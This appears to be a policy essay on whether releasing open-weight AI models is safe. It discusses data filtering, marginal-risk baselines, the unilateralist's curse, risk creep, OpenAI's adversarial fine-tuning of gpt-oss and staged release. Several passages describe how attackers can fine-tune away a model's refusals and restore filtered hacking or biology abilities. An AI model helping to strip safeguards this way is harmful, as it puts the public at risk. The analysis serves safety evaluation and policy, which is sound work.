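Modular training has to pass the same two tests as filtering. The dangerous knowledge must stay in its compartment during training, which is harder if the subject overlaps with material the rest of the model must learn. The published part must also not relearn that knowledge quickly when an attacker trains it on the missing text. Modular training has a further weakness, because the developer still holds the complete model, and someone who stole it from the developer's servers would get everything the open version lacked.

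### Resistance to retraining

A developer can try to make a finished model hard to retrain instead of keeping knowledge out of it. In one approach, the developer repeatedly simulates an attacker's fine-tuning during training and adjusts the weights each time so that the attack makes less progress. In another, called unlearning, the developer tries to erase knowledge the model already has.

Casper and colleagues state that anyone with enough data and fine-tuning can undo the safeguards of any model, so developers can at most make doing so sufficiently onerous. A safeguard is therefore best measured by the effort needed to defeat it, which changes over time.

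Suppose a developer wants the cost of restoring a dangerous ability to stay above $10,000 for three years. If better hardware cuts the cost of training by a factor of 1.4 each year, the safeguard must cost about $27,000 to defeat on the day of release. If hardware and better training methods together cut the cost fourfold each year, it must cost $640,000. Retraining in the *Deep Ignorance* experiments cost a few hundred dollars, far below either figure.

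Those experiments used a small model, and leading open models are hundreds of times larger. Each step of retraining takes more compute on a larger model, which makes a filter harder to defeat. But larger models also learn more from each example, so an attacker may need fewer steps, and a larger model may be better at reconstructing a missing subject from related ones. Filtering could protect the models that matter most if the compute needed to defeat it rises steeply with model size, but if that compute rises slowly, filtering delays attackers by a few months at best.

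The cost of training an equally capable model from scratch sets an upper limit on any such protection, since nobody would pay more than that to modify an existing one. The practical limit is probably much lower, because the downloaded model already has general intelligence, and an attacker who wants one ability needs only the data for that ability.

Skill is also a weaker barrier than it used to be. Fine-tuning a large model once took an experienced engineer, but AI agents now do much of that kind of programming, and an attacker could use one open model to help retrain another.

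### What Kimi K3.1 Pro lost and kept

Removing a capability by filtering training material is much harder for hacking, as Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro shows. According to Constantin, removing hacking material from its training lowered its score on Moonshot's own test only from 90.5 to 81 per cent, while its predecessor, Kimi K3, had scored 33.3 per cent.

Without the cut, the new model would have scored 57.2 percentage points higher than K3. With it, the model still scored 47.7 points higher, so Moonshot gave up about a sixth of the improvement. But the cut also doubled the share of tasks the model failed, from 9.5 to 19 per cent. If those extra failures were mostly the hardest tasks, the cut may have mattered more than the scores suggest, but an attacker who had been using K3 still got a far better tool.

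So much skill may have survived for either of two reasons, which have different implications. One is that exploiting software is mostly programming. A model that can read unfamiliar code, work out why it crashes and keep trying for hours has most of the skills it needs, and Moonshot kept the general coding tasks that teach them. If so, a developer could remove every mention of hacking from the data and still produce a model that is good at it.

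The other reason is that Moonshot removed security material late in training. Maier explains that K3.1 Pro uses the same base as K3 and differs mainly in post-training, which teaches a pretrained model to carry out tasks. Whatever K3 had learned about security in pretraining was presumably still there, and the additional training may have taught the model to use it. O'Brien and colleagues, by contrast, filtered the data from the start of training. K3.1 Pro was therefore not a fair test of filtering for cyber, which would require a large model trained without security material at every stage.

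The first explanation probably accounts for more of the result. Kimi's hacking skill had risen with general training, and gpt-oss had mostly failed at hacking for reasons unrelated to security. But the Kimi scores alone are not enough to confirm this.

The same figures put a rough limit on what an attacker could gain by reversing the cut. The uncut version had all of Moonshot's security material and scored 9.5 points higher, so an attacker who restored all of it should gain about as much. They would also need to reproduce training that Moonshot ran on a model of nearly 3 trillion parameters. Relearning is therefore a smaller worry for K3.1 Pro than the 81 per cent that comes with the download.

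Moonshot could have removed more, but only by taking out things its customers want. A programmer trying to find out why a server keeps crashing and someone trying to break into that server both need a model that can trace a memory error through thousands of lines of code. Defenders need this ability too, since they have to find a flaw before they can fix it. Casper and colleagues list offensive hacking and defensive security as an example of abilities so intertwined that researchers don't yet know whether filtering can separate them.

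### Whether biology is different

Biology looks more favourable for the displacement plan. Much of what a model could contribute to a biological attack is specialised knowledge found in an identifiable literature, and most users will never ask about it. A model can draft contracts, write software and teach calculus without being trained on any virology. No everyday request exercises the dangerous skill, as the one about the crashing server does. This fits the finding that the effect of filtering out a whole scientific field can last, and suggests that a developer should remove virology broadly, not just a short list of dangerous papers.

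The stakes also differ between cybersecurity and biology. When someone finds a flaw in a browser, its maintainer can often send a fix to every user within days. Amodei worries that sufficiently capable models may be able to turn pandemic-level viruses into weapons quickly and with widely available materials, while defence would take years even in the best case. He cites Operation Warp Speed, the American programme that accelerated Covid-19 vaccines, as a successful response that was still slow. He presents this as a concern that testing should settle, and the companies that signed the open letter in favour of open weights expect broad access to help defenders more than attackers. If Amodei is right, removing a model's dangerous abilities would do the most good in biology, where they also appear easier to separate from everyday work than in cybersecurity.

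Some of the relevant ability is practical, however. Laboratory work goes wrong in ways that papers seldom describe, so a model that can diagnose a failed experiment might help an attacker more than one that can recite a method. Diagnosing failed experiments was the one area of biology where gpt-oss clearly outperformed other open models, despite OpenAI's partial filtering. A model could learn this skill from harmless experiments, such as a student's failed attempts to grow yeast, and then apply it to more dangerous work. A filter aimed at dangerous pathogens would not remove that harmless material.

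Biology is harder to test as well. Anthropic could let GLM-5.3 attack a real browser inside a sealed computer and count the successes. Nobody can responsibly run the equivalent experiment with a pathogen, so developers rely on written questions and harmless substitutes. A developer who filters virology out of the training data can show that its model fails to answer those questions, but it is much harder to show that the model would be useless to someone with a laboratory, a search engine and a few weeks to retrain it.

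## What would have been freely available anyway

A developer that cannot keep a dangerous ability out of its weights may still argue that attackers would soon have got the same ability from someone else. If that is true, the release does little of the harm that the objection's fourth premise attributes to earlier access. Testing the argument requires estimating what people could have downloaded for free, and from what date, if the developer had kept its weights private.

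### Three baselines

How harmful a release looks depends on the baseline it is compared with. Suppose a new open model can complete 64 of 100 hacking tasks, while an amateur with a search engine and no AI can complete 5. The best open model already available completes 60, and in six weeks a rival will publish one that also completes 64.

The new model lets the amateur complete 59 more tasks than they could with no AI at all, but only 4 more than they could with the open models that exist today. Compared with the open models that would have appeared without the release, it adds 4 tasks for six weeks and none after that. All three figures are correct, but only the last isolates the effect of this developer's decision. The first measures how far open models in general have changed what an amateur can do, and most of that change came from earlier releases.

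Comparing a release only with today's models can overstate or understate the advantage it gives attackers, because that advantage also depends on how soon someone else would have released an equally capable model. Suppose today's models complete 60 tasks. Releasing one that completes 90 gives attackers only a few days' head start if a rival is about to publish its equal. Releasing one that completes 64 gives them a small advantage that lasts two years if nobody else would have matched it before then.

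*Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting*, a review of AI developers' safety policies, found that developers were inconsistent about whether they compared a model with a world without modern AI or with the riskiest models already available. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) adds that it is often unclear whether the baseline should include a company's own earlier systems or only its competitors'. It also recommends stating increases in risk in absolute terms, since a 5 per cent rise in heart attack deaths is far worse than a 5 per cent rise in shark attack deaths.

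### Time brought forward

A release brings a capability forward by the time between the release date and the date when equal capability would have been freely available anyway. If a developer releases a model on 1 March and a rival would have published its equal on 15 April, that time is 45 days. If an equally capable open model is already available, it is zero.

The calculation has to be done separately for each dangerous field. The table shows two hypothetical models, both released on 1 March 2027, with the date on which equal capability would otherwise have been freely available.

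| Model | General ability | Cyberattack | Biology |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong all-rounder | 1 May (61 days) | 1 April (31 days) | Already free (0 days) |
| Biology specialist | Already free (0 days) | Already free (0 days) | 1 December (275 days) |

The all-rounder would get more press coverage, but the specialist would give attackers a biological capability nine months earlier, even though it would not top any general ranking. Kimi K3.1 Pro was closer to the all-rounder. It led open models overall but trailed a DeepSeek model on Moonshot's hacking test, so by that measure it did not make any hacking capability freely available sooner.

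When open models improve steadily, dividing a new model's lead by their rate of improvement gives a rough estimate of how early it arrives. A model 8 points ahead of an open frontier that rises 4 points a month is about two months early. The estimate is much less reliable when progress comes in jumps.

The harm from a release is the extra damage that attackers do in that interval, because afterwards they would have had the capability anyway. Some of that damage, such as a pandemic, would continue long after the interval ends. Defenders could also have used the interval to prepare. In a comment to a US government agency, OpenAI (2024) predicted that the capabilities of frontier models "will eventually proliferate widely", and argued that a developer with a dangerous model should warn people before wide release so that they have time to prepare. For example, operators of critical infrastructure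 could use the model to find their own weaknesses, and companies that make DNA to order could improve their screening. OpenAI compared this to security researchers keeping a software flaw secret until the software's maker has fixed it. Sixty days could therefore matter a great deal if defenders are halfway through such work, but much less if nobody has started.

### The marginal-risk framework

*On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani et al., 2024) sets out the best-known method for making such comparisons. It defines the marginal risk of open models as how much they add to the risk of deliberate misuse already posed by closed models or older technology such as web search. The paper appeared while the US Department of Commerce was preparing a report for the president on open weights. Researchers disagreed about the dangers at the time, partly because they were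 making different assumptions.

An analyst using the framework first names a specific threat and the people who might carry it out, then describes how serious the threat already is without open models and what defences exist. The analyst then looks for evidence that open models make the threat worse, considers how defenders could adapt, and states what remains uncertain. Kapoor and colleagues applied these six steps to seven studies of misuse and found six of the studies incomplete. One study, for instance, showed that open models could give accurate information about pathogens that could cause pandemics, but the same information was already on the internet.

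Applying the framework did not always produce a case for openness. The authors judged the marginal risk low for automated searches for software flaws, but considerable for sexual images of real people made without their consent, because open image models had made such images much easier for non-experts to produce and defences were weak. They made the judgement on software flaws in early 2024, when they knew of no evidence that malicious users had automated such searches with open models. Anthropic's experiments with GLM-5.3 show how quickly such a judgement can go out of date.

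Readers of the authors' newsletter, AI Snake Oil, took "marginal" to mean small, and the authors explained that it meant "compared with the alternatives". One reader asked why a study showing that language models could help scale up phishing, the use of fraudulent emails to steal passwords or money, did not count as evidence of marginal risk. The authors replied that closed models could not prevent this either, because the text of a phishing email looks innocent and only the link is malicious. The reader objected that a company running a closed service can also see who is asking and what else they have asked for. How much risk open models add therefore depends partly on how well closed services catch abuse.

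The approach spread quickly. By January 2025, the *International AI Safety Report* (2025) described a high-level consensus that the risks of openness should be judged by marginal risk. AI companies also began to use it in their own deployment decisions. *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* (Williams, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025) found that at least six of the thirteen organisations with published safety frameworks referred, explicitly or implicitly, to marginal risk relative to competitors. Anthropic and OpenAI, for example, allowed themselves to relax their safeguards if a rival reached a dangerous capability without comparable protection. According to *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), Google DeepMind also came to accept such comparisons in its framework as a justification for deployment.

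Kapoor and colleagues warned that their framework was not a complete guide to release decisions. It offers no way to weigh a release's benefits against its risks, leaves out dangers that nobody has thought of, and does not get developers to coordinate. Much of the later criticism concerns what happens when companies use marginal risk to make these decisions. Williams and colleagues find it hard to imagine an aviation company persuading a regulator to let it lower its safety measures because a competitor had caused more deaths. They also doubt that companies can compare risks accurately, since a rival may keep some of its safeguards secret or exaggerate what its model can do.

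Outsiders can at least test the rival model directly if its weights are open, but a comparison on release day may not hold for long. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* points out that later fine-tuning can make an open model more dangerous. Two models may have the same scores at release even if one is far easier to improve.

### Testing the reply that someone else will release it

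"Someone else will release it anyway" is true only if a rival will soon publish the weights of a model that is equally capable in the dangerous field, whether or not the first developer releases its own. The rival's model must also be as useful to attackers.

In 2026 leading open models have overtaken one another within months, so the first two claims are plausible for general ability. They are less certain for a particular dangerous capability, because the rival may have filtered virology out of its training data or decide to keep its best model closed.

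The expected delay can be much longer than the most likely one. Suppose a developer gives a 70 per cent chance that a rival will match its model in two months, a 20 per cent chance that this will take eight months and a 10 per cent chance that it will take two years. The most likely delay is two months, but the expected delay is 0.7 × 2 + 0.2 × 8 + 0.1 × 24 = 5.4 months. Nearly half of that comes from the least likely case. A developer that considered only the most likely date would underestimate by more than half how much sooner its release makes the capability freely available.

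*eas forgot what marginal means*, a post on a forum for effective altruists, criticises people who call a future inevitable and then measure their own effect against it. The post accepts speculation but objects to treating a possibility as a fact. A rival's model already in public testing is good evidence of what will soon be freely available, and much stronger evidence than a general belief that "the Chinese laboratories will get there", particularly for one specialised skill.

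The claim that the rival will release its model regardless is harder to establish, because the rival may be reasoning the same way. Suppose one company plans a release in March because it expects a competitor to publish in April, and the competitor plans to publish in April because it expects the March release. Each can truthfully say that its restraint would change little, but if both held back, neither model would appear. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* warns that companies may each behave recklessly partly because they expect their competitors to.

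Even if an equal model arrives on time, attackers may not use it as readily. Williams and colleagues list three conditions under which a company can weaken its safeguards to match a competitor's without increasing misuse, and the same conditions apply to publishing weights. Attackers must know about the other model, be able to switch to it easily, and gain nothing from using the two together. Williams and colleagues doubt the first two conditions and think the third is unlikely to hold, because models with different strengths can do more harm together than either could alone.

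A developer following the displacement plan wants to win over ordinary users, so it will advertise its model, document it well and make it easy to install. This will also help some attackers who would never have found or managed to run an obscure rival. For these attackers, the release brings access forward by more time than a comparison of release dates suggests.

### Whether being replaceable excuses the release

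Even if an equal model would have appeared at almost the same time, philosophers disagree about whether that excuses the developer. Jonathan Glover discussed the question in a 1975 essay, "It Makes No Difference Whether or Not I Do It". His main example is a scientist who takes a job developing chemical and biological weapons. The scientist admits that it would be better if nobody did this work, but says, correctly, that someone else will take the job if he refuses. Glover observes that a contract killer could offer the same excuse, and that most people would not take it very seriously. But he also thinks the excuse is very hard to refute if one judges acts mainly by their consequences.

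Glover accepts that way of judging. According to *Making No Difference* (2021), a set of notes for an ethics course at Pomona College, he thinks that an act that makes no difference is not wrong, but that such acts are rarer than they seem. The scientist who refuses weapons work can do more useful research instead, and refusing on principle may affect how colleagues regard such work. Glover adds that these side effects do not always make it wrong to accept. A scientist with a large family to support, no influence and no other job offers might be justified in doing so.

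By that reasoning, a prominent AI company has a weaker excuse than an obscure one. If a well-known developer withholds a model and explains why, others may take the danger more seriously, whereas a small laboratory's decision might go unnoticed. Glover also describes spirals, in which each person's choice influences the next, as when people abandon a currency because others are doing so. A norm against releasing dangerous weights could collapse in the same way, and the first few companies to break it would then do harm beyond what their own models cause.

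Some people reject Glover's starting point and think that failing to do one's share is unfair even when doing it would change nothing. In their view, a developer that breaks a shared norm of restraint does wrong even if a rival was certain to break it the next day.

Glover's scientist and an AI developer also face factually different situations. The weapons laboratory has one vacancy, which someone else will fill if the scientist declines. Kuhn points out in *Replaceability arguments are overblown* that many firms have no fixed number of places and hire every qualified person they can find, so a person who declines leaves the firm with one fewer employee. Open models resemble both situations. Any number of developers can publish, so one that holds back leaves fewer open models available. But the open frontier depends only on the best model, so holding one back doesn't lower the frontier once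 a rival has published an equal one.

### When the most optimistic developer decides

The reply is most convincing when many companies could publish a similar model. But a large number of potential publishers also makes a mistaken release more likely. *The Unilateralist's Curse* (Bostrom, Sandberg and Douglas, 2013) describes this problem in a group of people who all want what is best for everyone, where each judges independently whether an action would be good and any one of them can take it alone. If the action is harmful, the person most likely to take it is the one who has overestimated its value the most. One of the paper's examples is the introduction of wild rabbits to Australia, which many people could have done and one landowner did in 1859.

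In their model, each of *N* agents estimates the action's true value with a random error and acts if the estimate is above zero. If *p* is the chance that one agent wrongly judges a harmful action to be good, the chance that at least one agent takes it is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*N*. If the action's true value is −1 and the errors are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, *p* is about 16 per cent. The chance that someone acts is then about 50 per cent with four agents and 82 per cent with ten.

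A cautious agent can allow for this by asking how good the action would be if everyone else had judged it harmful, because the agent's choice decides the outcome only in that case. Bostrom and colleagues calculate that, under certain assumptions about how good such actions usually are, each of two agents should act only if it estimates the action's value at more than 0.54. With four agents, the threshold rises to 1. In the example above, using that threshold would cut the chance that at least one of four agents takes the harmful action from 50 to about 9 per cent.

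This caution would also prevent some good releases. With the same bar, the chance that any of the four takes an action whose true value is +0.5 falls from 99 to 77 per cent. *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* defends unilateral action in general. But the case for a higher bar is stronger for open weights than for most actions, because nobody can recall a model if the optimist turns out to be wrong. Bostrom and colleagues note that the curse is worse when the action is irreversible.

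AI developers also differ from the agents in the model. They read the same research and run similar tests, so their errors overlap, which makes the curse weaker than the formula implies. But they earn money and prestige from releases, which gives all of them a reason to be too optimistic.

Caution also works far better when everyone adopts it. If five developers could publish the harmful model and one refuses to, the chance that somebody publishes falls only from 58 to 50 per cent, so that developer can fairly complain that its restraint achieved little. Bostrom and colleagues therefore suggest remedies that involve the whole group: sharing evidence before anyone acts, making the mental adjustment described above, or leaving the decision to a body that everyone accepts.

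### Small steps that add up

Even accurate comparisons can permit a large increase in danger if developers make them one release at a time. Suppose developers agree that a release is acceptable if it scores no more than 3 points above the best existing open model on some test of dangerous ability. The best open model scores 40, and ten companies in turn release models that each add 2 points, which raises the open frontier to 60. Every release passes, although a single jump from 40 to 60 would have failed. Frontier Model Forum's *Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds for Frontier AI Frameworks* (2025) calls this "risk creep". The baseline only rises, because published weights stay available and each new model becomes the starting point for the next comparison.

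*marginal risk is bs*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argues that a company can pass a marginal-risk test by taking smaller steps at the same pace. It also notes that if ten companies each add 1 per cent to the risk every month, the total grows by 10 per cent a month. At that rate, the risk more than triples within a year.

Glover's essay also applies to harm that builds up in this way. Glover imagines a hundred armed bandits raiding a village where a hundred people are each about to eat a hundred beans. If each bandit steals one villager's lunch, each has clearly done harm. If each bandit instead takes one bean from every plate, no villager would notice the loss of a single bean, so each bandit claims to have harmed nobody, but the villagers still go hungry. Glover concludes that each bandit is responsible for a hundredth of the total harm. By the same rule, a company that contributed 2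 of the 20 points in the example above would be responsible for a tenth of the resulting harm, even if its own contribution looked trivial.

Glover limits this rule to harms that come in degrees. An election is different because a candidate either wins or loses, and a single vote usually changes nothing. Some dangerous abilities may be more like an election. If a model is useless for making a weapon until it can complete every step, the release that supplies the last step matters far more than those before it. But developers rarely know in advance which release that will be.

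If each release is compared with today's open models, the increases can still be added up, as the ten steps of 2 points add up to 20. Comparing each release with what rivals would have released anyway can hide most of the total. A commenter on *marginal risk is bs* imagines three companies, each with an 80 per cent chance of building an AI able to kill everyone and a 10 per cent chance of making it safe. The first to succeed decides the outcome. The risk of disaster is 89.28 per cent with three companies and 86.4 per cent with two, so each company can say it adds only 2.88 percentage points. Those three contributions add up to less than a tenth of the total risk.

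Williams and colleagues compare this to a man who works in five asbestos mines and dies of a disease that any two of them would have been enough to cause. Each owner can say the man would have died anyway, but courts in some countries would hold all five liable.

One proposed remedy is to compare every model with what was available on a fixed date. The Frontier Model Forum reported in 2025 that Anthropic used 2023 as the baseline for its initial assessments, before taking safeguards into account. With a fixed baseline, the ten releases in the example would show gains of 2, 4, 6 and so on up to 20, and the later ones would attract scrutiny. The Forum, whose members are leading AI companies, objects that a developer that followed the standard would be at a disadvantage if others ignored it, and that threats change for reasons unrelated to AI.

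Another remedy is to limit total risk, as other dangerous industries do. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) cites the American aviation standard, under which failures that would prevent a safe flight and landing should occur no more than once in a billion flight hours. Britain's nuclear regulator treats a risk of death above 1 in 10,000 per plant per year as unacceptable. Nobody can yet estimate the risks of an AI model in such terms. Developers mostly set limits on capabilities instead, and Ziosi and colleagues caution that these leave out much of what determines harm.

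European transport regulators use relative comparisons without this problem. Under a rule called GAMAB, from its French initials, a new system must be at least as safe overall as the best existing practice, so the standard tightens as technology improves. AI developers who compare their models with the most dangerous one available do the reverse, and their standard loosens whenever someone recklessly releases a more dangerous model. OpenAI tried to prevent this by promising that if a competitor's conduct led it to relax its safeguards, it would still keep them stronger than the competitor's. That promise gives less protection when weights are open, because an attacker can remove the stronger safeguards as well as the weaker ones.

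Like Greenblatt's danger threshold, a fixed baseline or an absolute limit would hinder the displacement plan once the open frontier had passed it, because it would block even a safer model that only matches the leader. A cap on how fast the open frontier may rise would avoid this, since a model that only matches the leader uses up none of the allowance. *marginal risk is bs* raises the idea of a permitted rate, though its author has not seen anyone propose one. The cap would have to cover all developers together, because ten companies with separate allowances could raise the frontier ten times as fast. The developers would then have to agree on who may use the allowance first, and a single developer outside the agreement could use it all up with one release.

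## Testing a release against the best open models

A developer that wants to publish a model without advancing the open frontier has to compare it with existing open models before releasing the weights. OpenAI's August 2025 study of gpt-oss is an unusually detailed public example.

OpenAI asked two questions about releasing gpt-oss. The first was whether an attacker could retrain the model to reach the High level in the company's safety policy, the Preparedness Framework. In biology, a High model gives novices enough help to create known biological threats. The second was whether the release would significantly advance what open models could do in biology. The answers can differ, because a model far ahead of every open rival may still be too weak to help anyone make a weapon. It is also possible for a model to be above the High level but add little, if an equally capable open model is already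 available.

### OpenAI's worst-case versions of gpt-oss

Developers of earlier open models had mostly reported how often the model refused unsafe requests. Wallace and colleagues thought this was the wrong test, since an attacker would alter the model first. They therefore altered gpt-oss as an attacker might, assuming one with technical skill and a computing budget of at least a million dollars who could not train a model of this quality from scratch. They first trained it to stop refusing, which brought refusals close to zero without making it less capable. They then trained one version further on biology, with access to a web browser, and another on hacking exercises.

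In biology, the researchers compared the retrained gpt-oss with o3, a closed OpenAI model that the company had judged to be below High, and with the open models DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking. The retrained gpt-oss scored one point above o3 on a test of tacit knowledge, the practical know-how that papers leave out, and below o3 on the other three tests. It was generally the strongest of the open models, but it had a clear lead only on diagnosing failed experiments. It was about level with Kimi K2 on tacit knowledge and slightly ahead of DeepSeek's model at finding mistakes in laboratory protocols. On long written questions about the stages of creating a biological threat, the differences were within the noise.

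SecureBio, a non-profit that works on risks from biotechnology, ran four further tests with OpenAI. On average, the retrained gpt-oss did about as well as o3 and three to five points better than DeepSeek's model with a browser. Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking came out too late to be included, so the comparison may have left out the strongest open competitor.

The open rivals were at a further disadvantage because Wallace and colleagues did not retrain them, although an attacker could have. They acknowledge that this understates the worst those models could do. The study therefore probably exaggerates gpt-oss's lead, which makes the finding that the lead was small more reassuring.

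Retraining improved gpt-oss's hacking scores by less than the margin of error, and no version beat o3. In simulated networks where a model had to link several steps into an attack, every model scored zero without hints. Wallace and colleagues compared gpt-oss only with o3 at hacking, so their results don't show how it ranked among open models. OpenAI's stated conclusion about the open frontier therefore covers only biology. This mattered little in 2025, when even o3 failed at the harder tasks. But GLM-5.3 is now freely available and can build working browser attacks, so a developer repeating the study today would have to include open models in the hacking tests.

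OpenAI concluded that on most of the biology tests, at least one existing open model came close to the retrained gpt-oss without any retraining. But Kimi K2 came closest on one test and DeepSeek's model on another. Someone who wanted a single model that was good at every step would therefore have gained more from gpt-oss than these separate comparisons imply, though a more organised attacker could have used both of those models.

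The study may also have missed some of what gpt-oss could do. Wallace and colleagues gave it only basic tools, and their hacking exercises included no undiscovered flaws in real software. They did not try training it on the documents that OpenAI had filtered out of its training data, which they thought might add more than their own method did. Attackers may also get much more out of the same weights with a later retraining method.

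### What METR asked OpenAI to change

Before the release, OpenAI had outsiders review the method, including METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities. METR worked from an early draft of the study, a description of the training data, and transcripts from a trial run on another OpenAI model, o4-mini. It made 17 recommendations and marked six as urgent.

Two of METR's urgent requests concerned ProtocolQA, which tests whether a model can find mistakes in laboratory protocols. o3 had already passed the expert level on OpenAI's three other biology tests, so it was important that ProtocolQA measure what it was meant to. METR asked for extra checks on the test and for training material that resembled it more closely. An earlier version of ProtocolQA had overestimated performance. OpenAI reran all the models on a corrected version and added a training set of real protocols into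 which o3 had inserted errors.

METR also wanted to know how much scores would rise if the model had more computing power during the test, how many of its failures were really refusals, and what resources the imagined attacker had. A model that refuses to answer is much less reassuring than one that doesn't know the answer, and a single score doesn't show which happened. OpenAI supplied at least some of the information METR wanted.

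The remaining urgent request was for clear criteria for calling a model High. OpenAI replied that it had set internal thresholds for biology in advance, but it did not disclose them or explain how it had chosen them. METR counts this request as partly addressed and the other five urgent items as implemented. Overall, OpenAI says it adopted nine of the 17 recommendations, while METR counts eight. The missing thresholds matter more than this disagreement over one item, because an outsider can repeat OpenAI's tests and still not know what score would have stopped the release.

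The review had narrow terms. OpenAI considered only recommendations it could carry out within 14 business days, and METR had to submit its account to OpenAI for approval. METR says the approval requirement did not change its conclusions, though it removed one reference to the confidential draft at OpenAI's request. The review looked at whether an attacker could push the model to High, and did not judge whether OpenAI should publish the weights. It also excluded some routes to a more dangerous model, such as a biology start-up retraining gpt-oss extensively for its own research and publishing the result for others to build on, without anyone intending harm.

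### How large a lead a test can miss

A small test can fail to detect a lead of several points. Suppose two models each answer about half of 150 questions correctly. If the testers treat all the answers as independent, the standard error of the difference between the two scores is √(2 × 0.25 ÷ 150), or about 5.8 percentage points. The gap must then reach about 11 points before chance is an unlikely explanation, so a developer could truthfully report no significant advance when its model was eight points ahead. Comparing the models question by question or running each several times would usually lower that threshold.

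A stricter rule would put the burden of proof on the developer, which would name in advance the largest lead it would accept, perhaps 3 points, and publish only if the whole margin of error fell below that. By the same calculation, a model exactly level with its best rival would need a test of more than 2,100 questions to pass. Good questions on laboratory practice are expensive. OpenAI had biologists with doctorates write new ones from protocols they had used themselves, and got three questions on each of 52 protocols. The stricter rule could therefore block harmless releases because nobody has written enough questions.

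It is hard to say how a developer should settle this. A wider margin seems defensible when all the models are far from dangerous, as they were at hacking in 2025. Once the best open models are close to giving real help with a weapon, a lead of eight points could matter a great deal, and the developer has much more reason to pay for a larger test.

The gpt-oss release suggests that a model can pass a test of this kind and still be attractive. Its general reasoning approached that of o4-mini. OpenAI reports that it scored 57.6 on HealthBench, which tests answers in realistic conversations about health, while o3 scored 59.8. A clinic that cannot send patients' data to an outside company would care about that result, not about the model's knowledge of pathogens. The model was also widely downloaded, although download counts do not show which models those users would otherwise have chosen, or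 whether those models were less safe.

### Inkling and the risks that scores leave out

Thinking Machines Lab also compared its models with other open ones before it released Inkling and Inkling-Small in July 2026. Its internal tests covered weapons-related science and hacking, a broad range of other misuse, and harmful requests in text, images and sound across 17 languages. The last group of tests paired each harmful request with a harmless one that looked similar, so a model could not do well by refusing everything. The results were similar to those of other open-weight models.

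Four outside organisations had early access to Inkling. Scale AI looked for violations of the company's rules, and Handshake AI tested how the model treated vulnerable users, including people at risk of suicide. FAR.AI tried to draw out dangerous scientific and hacking abilities, and Apollo Research looked for scheming and sabotage by the model. The company also ran a fine-tuning study to find the model's worst-case abilities, as OpenAI had done.

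Thinking Machines Lab called a finding that a model does not advance the frontier of dangerous capabilities "important but not sufficient". It also considered whether Inkling's ability to handle images and sound, its capacity for customisation or its accessibility would make harmful abilities meaningfully easier to use. For example, an amateur who can show a model a photograph of a failed culture may get further than one who has to describe it in words, even if both models know the same amount of biology. The company judged that these features were unlikely to add material risk.

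This additional condition is sensible, but it complicates the displacement plan because ordinary users also like models that accept photographs, install easily and adapt to their work. A developer trying to win them with convenience instead of capability would have to show that the convenience does not help attackers much. The other difficulty is that Inkling was not the most capable model at the frontier. Such a model can relatively easily produce results in line with its rivals, so the release is a poor guide to what Thinking Machines Lab would do with a model that clearly beat its rivals.

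### Staying behind the closed frontier

Some developers have compared their releases with closed models instead. EleutherAI, a volunteer research group formed in 2020, published several of the first large open language models while staying well behind the leading companies. Its GPT-NeoX-20B, released in February 2022, had 20 billion parameters, while OpenAI's GPT-3, released in 2020, had 175 billion. EleutherAI argued that releasing its model would contribute little to the race for more capable AI, because the companies racing hardest already had stronger models.

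That argument answers the worry that open releases help the leading laboratories, but not the five-step objection. GPT-NeoX-20B was the largest model of its type with public weights when it came out, so EleutherAI advanced the open frontier without advancing the closed one. The objection fails instead because a model of that quality could do little serious harm.

A developer whose rule is to stay behind the closed frontier can still displace the best open models, as long as those models trail the closed ones. On the index that Raschka used, the best closed model scored 368 and the best open one 337. A developer could publish a model that scored 350, which would lead the open models by 13 points and still be 18 points behind the best closed one. How safe this would be depends on the dangerous fields, where the gap may be different. Axios reports that GLM-5.3 scored 84.5 per cent on CyberGym,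 a test of finding known software flaws, and beat both of the leading American models of the time, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. Going by this test, a company with a rule against passing the closed frontier in any dangerous field would have had to hold GLM-5.3 back.

*Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* also recommends its strictest requirements for open models that exceed closed ones: the most intensive testing, an outside audit and continuous monitoring after release. A developer can learn from monitoring that people are misusing its model, but by then it can only warn others.

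A developer could also require a minimum lag, publishing weights only after closed models had been at the same level for some months. This would give defenders time to use those closed models to find and repair weaknesses. Displacement would be possible only if the lag were short enough. Closed models had first reached Kimi K3.1 Pro's overall score about three months before Raschka's comparison, so a three-month rule might just have allowed that release, but a six-month rule would have delayed it until stronger open models had probably appeared. The rule works badly if closed developers keep their best models from most defenders, who would then repair few weaknesses during the lag.

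### Holding the weights back while defenders prepare

Z.ai held back the weights of GLM-5.3 for two weeks while it gave selected security partners early access. It also offered to have a GLM model scan the code of open-source projects for flaws. According to Axios, the company claimed that its models had found more than 2,400 flaws, over 1,000 of them critical or of high severity, including some in the Linux kernel and in widely used VMware and Apache software. There was already some evidence that defenders could benefit, because Hugging Face, the main site for sharing open models, had used the earlier GLM-5.2 to investigate a break-in after leading American models refused to help.

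Two weeks is a short time for this work. Security researchers commonly give a software maker 90 days to fix a flaw before they publish it, and users then have to install the fix. Anthropic's tests after the release still found new flaws in a popular browser, so the early access had not uncovered every flaw GLM-5.3 could find.

A delay alone doesn't limit how capable a released model can be. After its two-week delay, Z.ai could have released a model of any strength, even one well ahead of the open leader, unless its tests in that time had changed its mind. A delay is therefore the easiest of these rules to combine with displacement, but only if it is brief. In the earlier example, a model is 8 points ahead of an open frontier that rises 4 points a month. Waiting two weeks would shrink its lead by about 2 points, while waiting 90 days would put it 4 points behind because the frontier would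 have risen 12.

Offering the model as a hosted service in the meantime would recover part of that loss. Customers could test it, build products on it and move to the downloadable version later. This wouldn't help a hospital that needs to keep all its data in the building, and such users are among those the displacement plan is mainly meant to reach.

Thinking Machines Lab proposes more stages, such as monitored access through a service, fine-tuning on the company's own computers, and access for vetted defenders. Each wider stage would depend on evidence from the previous one. The company recognises that every expansion also lets in more people who might misuse the model, and that the stages must move fast enough for defenders' findings to remain useful. OpenAI's earlier proposal to warn people before wide release would fit this scheme, and defenders' findings from the vetted stage would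 help the developer decide whether to continue.

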